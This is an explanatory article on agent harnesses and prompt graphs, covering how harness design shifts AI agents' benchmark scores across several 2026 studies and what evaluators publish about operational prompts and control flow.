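# Releasing agent harnesses and prompt graphs with AI evaluation results

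## What are an agent harness and a prompt graph?

An AI agent is a large language model combined with software that lets it act over many steps, such as reading files, running commands or searching the web, and use the results to choose its next action. Developers and outside evaluators measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring each attempt. They often publish the result as a single percentage next to the model's name, although it depends on the software as well as the model. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a bare model as something that answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no loop.

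An agent harness, which many sources call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It composes the text the model reads, carries out the actions the model requests, keeps track of what has happened, handles errors and determines when the attempt is over.

### One task, step by step

A small coding agent might make three kinds of model call. A planner call breaks the task into steps. A worker call carries them out with three tools, for reading files, editing files and running commands. A checker call reviews the finished work and either accepts it or sends it back with objections. All three calls go to the same model and differ only in their text. Real harnesses have this shape. The one in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), for example, coordinates planning, workers and a review against the original objective.

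The agent's task is to fix a calendar program that accepts 29 February in every year. The program should accept that date only in leap years.

The harness first fills in the planner's template with the task and a list of the project's files. The model replies with a plan to find the date check, correct it, and run the tests. The harness parses this reply as a numbered list to extract the steps. If the model had written a paragraph instead, the harness would have sent it an error message and prompted it again.

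Next the harness composes the worker's context, which is all the text the model receives in one call: the instructions, the task, the plan and a description of each tool. The model responds with a request to read a file. The model can only request a tool call, so the harness has to execute it. The harness opens the file, adds the contents to the history and calls the model again. One test run prints 3,000 lines, but the harness passes only the last 200 to the model. After a few more rounds, the code treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, the project's tests pass, and the worker reports that it has finished.

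The run continues after that report. The harness computes the difference between the old and new files and sends it, with the task, to the checker in a fresh context without the worker's history. The checker replies that 1900 is divisible by four but was not a leap year. The harness reads the verdict, forwards the objection to the worker, and lowers the number of permitted returns from two to one. The worker adds the rule for century years, the checker accepts the change, and the harness ends the run.

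Much of the text in this run came from neither the task nor the model's replies. An operational prompt is any text that the harness actually sends to the model during a run, so the term covers the three templates, the tool descriptions, the error message and the note that carries the checker's objection. These pieces are easy to overlook because they are scattered. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares several ways of getting an agent to check its own work, and some of them don't change the opening instructions, such as a reminder that arrives a few turns after an edit or a gate that reopens the work when the agent tries to finish. The paper also tests two versions of a separate critic. One sees the task and the agent's changes, and the other also sees the record of how the agent made them. A reader could not tell from the wording of the critic's instructions which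 evidence it had.

### The harness as three procedures

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, define a harness as a triple of procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. The run starts from the task's initial state $s_0$. As long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$, three steps repeat. The harness builds a context from the current state:

$$c_t = C_h(s_t)$$

The model replies to that context:

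$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The harness then acts on the reply, which yields an observation and the next state:

$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid x, s_t, a_t)$$

The state $s_t$ consists of the run's history, files, plan, environment condition and remaining budget at step $t$.

- $C_h$ decides what the model sees. It turns the state into a context $c_t$ by selecting instructions, tool descriptions and history. In the calendar task it picks the planner's, worker's or checker's template and fills it in.
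- $U_h$ decides how the state changes. It executes the model's action $a_t$ on the task $x$, collects the observation $o_t$ and produces the next state. Opening the file, trimming the test output and storing the checker's objection all belong here.
- $T_h$ decides when the run ends. In the example it ends the run when the checker accepts or when no returns remain.

The model $m$ performs only the middle step, $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the reply is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same context can yield different replies. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$, and the task's grader gives its whole trajectory $\tau$ a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. In their data, Wang and colleagues trace about a quarter of the variation in outcomes to the harness and its interaction with the model.

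The three procedures do not correspond to three files that someone could publish separately. For example, when Wang and colleagues hid an agent's tools behind a search function, they had to change both the descriptions in $C_h$ and the routing of calls in $U_h$. A harness may also contain more than ordinary code, because $U_h$ may call the model itself, for example to summarise old history. Each such call uses another operational prompt, and the model later reads the output as if it were the original record.

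Sources also disagree about where a harness ends. Wang and colleagues include prompts, tool formats, retry rules, stopping rules and output limits in the harness. They treat the task environment, the model-serving software and the time limit as fixed conditions outside it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts everything except the model, including the filesystem and the sandbox, the isolated machine in which commands run. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, also includes the runtime environment. Hugging Face records both this broad usage and a narrow one, in which the harness is only the loop that calls the model and runs its tools, and the prompts, tool descriptions and context management are called "scaffolding". A developer who announces the release of "the harness" could therefore mean a complete system or only a loop with no prompts in it.

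*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It requires a loop, a tool interface, active management of the context and at least one control that works even if the model ignores instructions. This excludes a bare loop that feeds the entire history back at every turn. The definition may suit classifying products, but it is a poor fit for checking scores, because a bare loop also produces scores and its simplicity helps explain them. The triple covers bare loops too.

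### Who chooses the next step

Orchestration logic is the code that decides which model call or tool call comes next. In a free loop, it does little more than send the model the same instructions and the growing history each time, and the model picks the next action. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word "agents" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and calls systems with predefined code paths "workflows". The calendar agent combines the two. Its planner, worker and checker run in a fixed order, but within the worker stage the model can read, edit and test in any order.

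A state machine moves more of the choice into the harness. It has named states and explicit rules for moving between them. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one to answer questions from a database, with six states: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. In Init the harness always lists the database's tables. After that, an error from the database moves the run to Error, a successful look at a table's columns moves it to Solve, and a successful query moves it to Verify, where the model judges its own answer. Each working state has its own instructions, and a counter stops the run after a maximum number of transitions. Formally, the transition rule is a function $\delta : S \times \Gamma^* \to S$ that maps the current state and the message history to the next state. In some designs $\delta$ only matches strings, such as the word "Error" in a tool's output. In others it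 uses a model to judge whether the problem is solved, so a rule that looks mechanical can contain a prompt.

Wu and colleagues also rewrote the prompt of a free loop to recommend much the same order of work as the state machine. With the GPT-4-Turbo of the time, that loop solved 58% of the questions and the state machine solved 69%. The two designs also had different instructions and examples, so the gap does not isolate the effect of moving the procedure from the prompt into code. The comparison does show that a procedure can be written in either the prompts or the code, so releasing only one can leave it out.

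Mixed designs are common, so the difference between a loop and a state machine is one of degree. In *SHERPA* (2025), the state machine lists the transitions available from the current state, some of which have guard conditions, and a model can choose among them. The list goes into the model's prompt, so the control structure becomes part of the operational text. *VERDICT* (2026), in which many agents verify parts of a program in parallel, applies a state machine to whole agents. Each agent is working, idle, waiting or terminated, and one that has used up its allotted work rounds leaves the queue permanently. In the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya see a broad shift in practice toward designs in which developers specify the transitions and models make local decisions.

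### Four conditions for a prompt graph

A prompt graph is an explicit, executable graph whose nodes are authored model calls or fixed program steps and whose edges carry data or control. The calendar agent has three model-call nodes, a planner, a worker and a checker. Edges run from the planner to the worker, from the worker to the checker, and from the checker either back to the worker or to the end.

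Macedo (2026) sets four conditions for a prompt graph in *What makes prompts a graph*, a companion to his paper on harnesses. Drawing those arrows is not enough to meet them. Each condition has a test question, and he argues for each by asking what would be lost without it.

| Condition | Test | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit structure | Can someone list the nodes and edges without running the system? | The flow retreats into scattered code or conversation, and nothing lists its steps |
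| Structure separate from prompt text | Can either one change without a rewrite of the other? | A new order of steps forces new prompts, and nobody can reuse a node or tune its wording while the structure stays fixed |
| Executable semantics | Does a runtime follow the graph when it schedules calls, routes outputs and manages state? | The graph is a picture that does not run |
| Status as an artifact | Can some tool other than the executor read the graph, for example to compare two versions? | The graph exists only as the trace of one run, with nothing to version or to check beforehand |

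The calendar agent meets the conditions if its developer writes the nodes and edges in a file that the harness reads and follows, and keeps the prompt text in separate files. The same agent written as a short script, with the prompts embedded in the code, would fail them, though it could behave identically. The conditions measure how easily an outsider can inspect and compare an agent's control flow, not how well the agent works. A script that fails them can still be enough to run the agent again.

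Macedo applies the test to six systems. Three qualify fully: LangGraph, a library in which developers build a graph of named nodes over a shared state; DSPy, which generates prompt text to fit a declared program structure; and Microsoft's Prompt Flow, which stores a graph of prompts and tools in a text file. Prompt Flow doesn't natively support cycles, so the checker's path back to the worker would have to be inside a single node. AutoGen and CrewAI, two frameworks for teams of agents, qualify in part because each has one mode with an explicit flow and another in which the order of work emerges as the agents interact. He excludes the subagents of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the main model selects each subagent and its input during the run.

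One author classified these systems under his own definition, using product documentation as it stood in July 2026. He reports that no second rater has repeated the exercise. The exclusion of Claude Code's subagents matters most for evaluation, because it means that some widely used agents have no prompt graph of their delegation to publish, only transcripts of their runs.

Some harnesses also fall between his categories. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness*, the planner writes a new graph of tasks during the run, and the harness checks it for missing fields, broken references and cycles before any work starts. Someone who wanted to know why such a run succeeded would need both the planner's graph and the checks the developers wrote.

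### The other thing called a harness

The evaluation runner is separate software that starts an agent on each task, such as the calendar task, and scores the outcome. Many sources call this a harness too. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an evaluation harness runs the tests from end to end, records the steps, grades the outputs and aggregates the results, while an agent harness enables a model to act. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, distinguishes the two by what they wrap. An agent harness wraps a model, whereas the harness of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bug reports in Python projects, wraps an agent.

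*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) used both kinds of harness. A runner called Harbor ran three agent harnesses (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK) on identical task files, with a limit of 900 seconds per attempt. Harbor could also pass a maximum of 40 turns to Goose and OpenHands-SDK, but OpenCode exposed no such setting through Harbor, so only the time limit applied to it. When a run ended therefore depended on both the runner and the agent harness. A runner that enforces a time limit acts during the task, which does not fit Macedo's distinction, where the agent harness acts during the task and the evaluation harness acts afterward.

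The checker and the runner's grader are also easy to confuse because both judge the work. The checker's verdict determines what the harness does next, while the grader's verdict becomes the score. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tracks one kind of disagreement between them, the "false pass", in which a harness treats an incorrect outcome as complete. If the checker had overlooked the year 1900, it would have accepted the calendar agent's work and the run would have ended, but the work would have failed a hidden test for that year.

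Suppose a developer publishes a score for this agent on a hundred such tasks. A reader who doubts the grading needs the final files and the hidden tests. A reader who suspects that the checker could see those tests can settle the question by reading the text that the harness sent to the checker. A reader who wants to run the agent again also needs the prompts, the orchestration logic, the tools and the runner's limits.

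## How much of an agent's score comes from the harness?

Researchers measure the effect of a harness by running one model on the same tasks in several harnesses. Their results range from no detectable difference to gaps of more than 30 percentage points, partly because the studies are designed differently. Some compare models with similar scores, while others include both strong and weak models. The harnesses may be finished products or may be built to differ from one another. Few studies repeat a run to measure how much a score varies when nothing changes.

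### Three models in three harnesses

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the harness often affects an agent's performance more than the model does when tasks are long and the models being compared have similar ability. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. Each of the nine model-harness pairs attempted every task twice, with the same 50-step limit, time allowed per step, task order and evaluation runner.

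The harnesses increased in complexity. The minimal one sent the model the whole history at every step, described every tool at length, passed on raw error messages and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarised older steps, retrieved the relevant ones, kept the context under about 32,000 tokens, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls up to three times. The full one added a self-check at every step, a detector for repeated actions, validation of the output and the option to roll back to an earlier state.

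The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. Changing the model within one harness moved the score by at most 5 points.

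A variance split puts these differences on one scale. It treats each score as the overall mean plus a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction, which is whatever the two effects leave unexplained:

$$B_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

The harness effects $\beta_h$ are the column means minus the overall mean. Their squares average

$$\frac{(-4.94)^2 + (-0.11)^2 + (5.06)^2}{3} \approx 16.7$$

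squared percentage points. The model effects $\alpha_m$ are the row means minus the overall mean, and their squares average about 0.6. For the interaction, take GLM in the full harness. The two effects predict a score of $58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06 \approx 63.2$, but GLM scored 65.5, so this pairing did 2.3 points better than its parts suggest. Over all nine cells, the squares of such gaps average about 1.8. The paper does not print this split, but it follows directly from the table. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variation and the model for about 3%.

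The paper's headline ratio of 7.8 measures something slightly different. Zhang and colleagues take the variance of each model's three scores and average it over the models, which gives 18.5. They divide this by the variance among the three models in each harness, averaged over the harnesses, which is 2.4 (both figures are rounded). Wang and colleagues, who use the same two averages in their medical study, prove that both contain the interaction between model and harness when every model runs in every harness. Here, 18.5 is the harness effect of 16.7 plus the interaction of 1.8, and 2.4 is the model effect of 0.6 plus the same 1.8. The harness effect on its own is about 30 times the model effect, so 7.8 is the more cautious summary.

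In the logs from the minimal harness, a model often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of what it had learned, or broke tests that had passed before. The improved harness seems to have helped by keeping the model more focused. The full harness seems to have helped by catching failed edits and test commands that tested nothing, so the model could correct them before submitting its work.

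### How much the design decided

The model effect was bound to be small because Zhang and colleagues picked three models with nearly identical scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice fits their claim, which covers only comparable models, but the grid doesn't measure how the harness effect compares with the effect of a real difference in ability. They also concede that the leaderboard scores themselves depend on harnesses, so there is not yet a clean way to decide which models are comparable.

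The harnesses, by contrast, were bound to differ because their designers built them to range from weak to strong. The result is sensitive to this choice, since removing the minimal harness lowers the harness effect from 16.7 to 6.7 squared points and the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. The variance describes only these three designs, because nobody has defined a population of harnesses that they could represent. The paper lists this among its open questions.

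The ranking reversals are the weakest part. A reversal occurs when the better of two models in one harness is the worse in another. The paper reports six reversals in nine comparisons, one for each combination of a pair of models and a pair of harnesses. Three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task solved in one of the two runs. Kimi leads GPT by that margin in the improved harness, and GLM leads Kimi by it in the minimal harness. In the first run alone, both gaps are ties and only three reversals remain. Those three all involve GLM, which overtakes the other two models in the full harness, and even they rest on differences of two to five tasks in a hundred.

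The direction of the harness effect is much better supported. All three models improved at each step up the ladder in both runs, and the ratio was 8.7 in the first run and 6.8 in the second. The grid is therefore good evidence that a poor harness can greatly lower the scores of three similar models, but much weaker evidence that any two harnesses in real use would differ as much.

Zhang and colleagues use public leaderboards as evidence about harnesses in real use. On SWE-bench Pro, another set of repository tasks, the six leading models' scores are within 4.9 points of each other in one standardised harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scores 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness. But different teams built these harnesses with different budgets, and the comparison cannot show which component caused the gain.

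### Larger comparisons

The largest study by number of runs, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about models. It covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Its "HAL harness" is an evaluation runner that can run different agent harnesses on the same benchmark. Few comparable results existed before the study, since only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same agent harness. But the study used only one or two agent harnesses per benchmark, so it provides less evidence about harness effects than the number of attempts suggests.

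Zhang and colleagues report very large gaps from the leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks in SWE-agent, a harness for editing code repositories, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. SWE-agent was built for this kind of task, so these figures show how much an unsuitable harness can lower a score, but not how much scores differ between two suitable harnesses.

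*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of seven harnesses with ten models. The current version has 300 workplace tasks, such as cleaning sales data or collecting application documents, and 274 of them involve only text. Each pairing attempted each task once. Scripts check the files the agent leaves behind and give partial credit for each completed part, but an agent that breaks a safety rule scores zero on the task.

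For nine of the ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness on the text tasks was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Calls to nonexistent tools explain part of this difference. In the runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 such calls in Goose, nearly all to a file-reading tool that OpenCode offers and Goose does not. Other models in Goose read files through the command line instead. In some tasks, Qwen regained access to the files but then kept reconsidering the details without writing a plan.

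The variance in the published scores can be split the same way as before. Each combination ran only once, so the Harness-Bench interaction column also includes chance variation between runs.

| Scores included | Model | Harness | Interaction | Share of harness plus interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full grid | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 | 97% |
| Zhang and colleagues, without the minimal harness | 0.3 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 96% |
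| Harness-Bench, all ten models | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 | 49% |
| Harness-Bench, without Qwen | 12.1 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 29% |
| Harness-Bench, without Qwen and Gemma | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 69% |

The first three numerical columns are in squared percentage points. Qwen produces most of the interaction in the full Harness-Bench grid. Without Qwen, the interaction falls from 19.9 to 2.9, and Gemma-4-31B, which scored about 10 points below the other remaining models, produces most of the remaining model effect. The last row covers only the eight models reached through their vendors' services. Their averages range from 65.8 to 70.7, so they are comparable in roughly the sense that Zhang and colleagues intend. Among these models, the model and the harness matter about equally. This agrees with the milder wording of the thesis, that harness variance is often "comparable to or larger than" model variance, but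 it is far from a ratio of 7.8.

The share in the last column can therefore go from 29% to 69% within a single dataset, depending on which models are included. The quarter that Wang and colleagues attribute to the harness and its interaction with the model may also depend on which models they tested. Their design is stronger in one respect, because they ran each of the 25 pairs of model and harness three times on every medical task, 8,025 attempts in all, so they can separate chance variation from interaction. They also found that harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how good the answers were on questions answered in both harnesses. A harness that stops too early or loses the answer file lowers the score without making the model's reasoning worse.

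### When the pairing matters more than the harness

Averaging over models can hide large harness effects that cancel out. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 configurations: five models in each of four harnesses, plus OpenAI's Codex with a GPT model and Claude Code with a Claude model, all on three benchmarks. On the 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the four shared harnesses averaged between 28% and 35%, while the five models averaged between 7% and 54%. Judged by these averages alone, the choice of harness seems to hardly matter.

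The individual pairs look very different:

| Model on Terminal-Bench 4 | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |

Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.2 points in PI. Each task counted once, and the 7.9-point lead is only five tasks, so it could be due to chance. The deficit in PI is 19 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. These results are stronger evidence that the gap between the two models depends heavily on the harness than that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

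Judging by the transcripts, several of these effects seem to come from small defaults in the harnesses. PI sets no time limit on a command unless the model does, and in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks, a final command never returned and blocked the run until the task's deadline. GPT-6 Astra sets explicit limits on most of its commands and does well in PI. OpenHands ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action. That rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit request with a required field missing. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, 5.6 to 11.1 points above its score in the second-best harness. These explanations come from a modest number of matched transcripts, and the researchers did not confirm them by changing one default at a time.

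The harness can also affect whether an agent follows rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, simulated a retail bank with a 40-section manual that paraphrases European consumer and money-laundering law. Four open-weight models each handled 156 customer cases in each of five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 conversations. A script then checked the agent's actions. A conversation counted as correct if the agent did everything required and nothing forbidden.

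Pooled across the models, the five harnesses differed by only 4.8 points, from 87.3% to 92.1% correct. For individual models, the gap between the best and worst harness ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 points. The model with the largest gap ranked first of the four when a reviewer checked its actions and last when it had to find the bank's policy through a search tool. The reviewer was the same model in a separate role, and it cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. Some failures persisted under every harness. Agents kept miscounting the 14 days in which a customer may withdraw from a loan, and the reviewer did not help, plausibly because it made the same mistake.

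Huyut fixed the hypotheses and tests before the runs. The test of whether harness effects differ between models gave $p = 0.07$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and he calls the evidence suggestive. The confidence intervals of neighbouring models also overlap, so the changes in rank are a reason not to rely on one harness, but the ordering of the models isn't reliable.

### A change of harness against a plain rerun

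Because a model's replies vary, two runs of an unchanged agent will also produce different scores. Most of the gaps above come from single runs, and without a rerun nobody can tell how much of a gap is due to the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the differences between harnesses with the differences between reruns. They ran seven models in three finished harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the last of which gives the model a single command-line tool and does not manage its context. They then reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed.

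Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median flip rate was:

- 13% when they reran the same model in the same harness,
- 13% when they changed the harness,
- 26% when they changed the model.

Flips go in both directions and mostly cancel, so the overall scores moved less than this. The agents' behaviour showed a similar pattern. A model edited about the same files after a change of harness as it did after a rerun, whereas a different model more often edited other files.

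Liu and Han point out that 45 tasks are too few to rule out moderate effects. At this rate of flips, a true difference of 13 points would be significant only about half the time. They therefore ran four of the models on another 447 tasks, 445 of which could be scored. In eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses, the data excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, and the data excluded an average difference of more than 2 points.

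A single run can easily mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference by a standard test. The difference was not significant over both runs together, but someone who had done only the second run would have reported a harness effect.

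Liu and Han did find differences between harnesses in some tests. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The model's replies sometimes hit the maximum length, and Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the lost tasks, but too few for a firm conclusion. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. The direction of the effect changed with the model, as in the 66-configuration study.

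The harnesses often differed most clearly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the harnesses' costs were within 10% of each other. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took more steps and the harness never shortened the history.

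The limit of 50 steps probably explains why Zhang and colleagues found such a large effect on tasks from the same benchmark. Their minimal harness often failed because the agent ran out of steps, whereas mini-SWE-agent, which is about as simple and scored about as well as two full products, took 141 steps per task with one model in Liu and Han's hard set. A harness that wastes steps would fail more tasks under a tight limit, but mainly cost more money under a loose one. No study has yet varied the step limit and the harness together, so this remains a conjecture.

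Poor integration with a benchmark can also be mistaken for a harness effect. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The adapter is part of the connection between the agent and the evaluation runner, so a reader who saw only the lower score would wrongly blame the harness.

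### Studies in which the models kept their order

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied research and engineering tasks that last 2 to 12 hours, such as speeding up a program or improving a trained model. They compared Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each developer's own harness, which for Claude is also Claude Code. They ran each combination of model and harness three times on all 36 tasks, with scores from 0 to 1.

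The three models ranked in the same order in every harness. Each model's best score in three attempts changed by at most 0.035 across harnesses. The average score was more sensitive to the harness. Kimi averaged 0.055 higher in its own harness than in Claude Code, and GPT averaged 0.019 higher. The harness seems to have affected how reliably a model reached its best result more than how good that result was. A benchmark that reports only the best attempt would mostly miss this effect.

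Rankings are more likely to hold across harnesses when the models' scores are further apart. In Claude Code, Claude averaged 0.739 and GPT 0.663, a gap four times as large as GPT's gain from using its own harness. This result is compatible with the reversals in other studies, where the models were often closer together. But it counts against the stronger claim that long tasks alone make the harness matter more than the model, since these tasks are among the longest used for such a comparison.

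*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional work, supports the same conclusion. According to Liu and Han's summary of its results, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. This comparison is somewhat biased towards showing a larger effect for models, because a range over twelve items tends to be wider than a range over five. Most combinations of model and harness were also run only once. One model's scores varied by 7.2 points across three harnesses, but without a rerun, some or all of that difference could be chance.

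These measurements do not support a single percentage for the harness's share of a score. When models differ clearly in ability, the choice of model usually matters more than the harness. Among models of similar ability, changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model, and some pairings of model and harness can gain or lose far more than the average. People also consult leaderboards most closely when models are closely matched, because a few points decide the order.

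### One harness for all, or the best one for each model

If the harness affects the score, an evaluator comparing models has to choose one. A locked harness is one specified harness applied unchanged to every model, so no developer can gain an unfair advantage by bringing better software. Zhang and colleagues accept this design as valid and cite Epoch AI, a research institute, which recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. But they caution that the resulting ranking holds only in that harness. In the 66-configuration study, locking OpenHands would have placed Claude above GPT on Terminal-Bench 4, while locking any of the other three harnesses would have reversed that order.

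A locked harness can also underestimate a model's ability. Developers increasingly train models on transcripts from a particular harness, and Liu and Han cite a study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained this way lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness. A harness without context compaction can also lower a model's score. When the history grows too long for the model's context, a harness with compaction summarizes the older parts and continues. Without compaction, the harness has to drop material or stop, so the score may reflect the context limit even though users of the finished product would never reach it.

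How much compaction matters depends on the task. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hard coding tasks, 11 of mini-SWE-agent's 45 attempts overflowed the context, compared with at most one for each of the two harnesses that compact. Most of those 11 were on tasks that the other two harnesses also failed, so the overflows hurt mini-SWE-agent's score less than their number suggests. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that openJiuwen's compression was triggered in only 1 of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks with Kimi K3.

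A much larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that humans can solve in full. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats the 62.7% score as the one to compare with other models. OpenAI's launch page described the model as saturating the benchmark, which is consistent only with the 99.9% score.

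The 62.7% score indicates how Astra compares with other models under common conditions, while the 99.9% score indicates what it can do with software made for it. Someone who wants to know whether a capability exists, for instance to judge a risk, has more reason to look at the higher score. Comparing that score with another model's score from the Standard harness would be a mistake. The 37.2-point difference also doesn't measure the value of compaction alone, because the two scores compare complete harnesses.

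Giving each model its best harness also poses problems. The developer's own product is not always the best one. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench 4, and Codex was never the best harness for GPT. An evaluator would have to try several harnesses, and the one that scores highest may do so by luck. A model tested with ten harnesses also has an advantage over one tested with two.

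Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model using one part of the tasks and measured the benefit on the rest, so that lucky results would not inflate it. Compared with using one shared harness, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and left the average score almost unchanged. For most of their models, then, a well-chosen locked harness lowered performance only slightly on average. The exceptions are severe mismatches such as Qwen in Goose, which evaluators using a locked design cannot detect because they have no results from other harnesses to compare.

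Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a factorial design as the alternative to a locked harness. The smallest version runs two models in two clearly different harnesses on the same tasks, and reports the variance across models and across harnesses, along with any reversals. Whichever design evaluators use, Zhang and colleagues want them to publish the configuration on a harness card. The extra runs need not be expensive. By the paper's accounting, the model calls for the three-by-three grid cost about $216, covering 100 coding tasks of moderate length. A grid over the research tasks of Li, Yang and colleagues would cost far more, since a single attempt with Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about $90.

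## What must be published about prompts and control flow?

When one model scores differently in two harnesses, the cause may be a sentence in a prompt, a retry limit or the wording of an error message. Readers can look for the cause only if the evaluator publishes the operational prompts and the orchestration logic, including any text the harness composes during the run.

### Eight kinds of operational prompt

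The system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions, such as its role, its limits and the format of its replies. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the whole system prompt of Ark, a small research prototype. The prompt has 33 lines, more than the loop that calls the model, and Ark sends it with every request. The first version had 13 lines, and Ark's developers refined it largely by trial and error, so two versions of the same agent can differ mainly in their instructions.

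Commercial coding agents have much longer prompts. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined three prompts, ranging from 245 lines for Google's Gemini CLI to 1,490 for Claude Code. The Claude Code prompt contained a general instruction to always use a task-list tool, but its sections on committing code contained an instruction never to use it. A summary such as "the agent keeps a task list" would omit this conflict, which could explain why two runs went differently.

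A task template wraps each benchmark task in fixed wording, with blanks that the harness fills. The calendar agent's planner template has two blanks, one for the task and one for the list of project files. A release also needs to include the rules for filling the blanks, because a label such as "files" doesn't show whether the list includes the tests or is cut off at a certain length.

The model also receives tool names, descriptions and argument formats as text. Mason found that the Claude Code prompt states three times, in slightly different words, that the agent must read a file before editing it. The rule appears in a general section and in the descriptions of the two tools that change files. An evaluator who published only the general section would leave out the two versions in the tool descriptions.

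Some harnesses add worked examples to their prompts. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) tested such examples in code generation, without an agent loop. When GPT-OSS-20B wrote Java, a fixed set of three examples lowered its accuracy. More carefully selected examples recovered most of the loss, but only with a suitable system prompt. If a harness picks new examples for each task, readers need the pool of examples and the selection rule.

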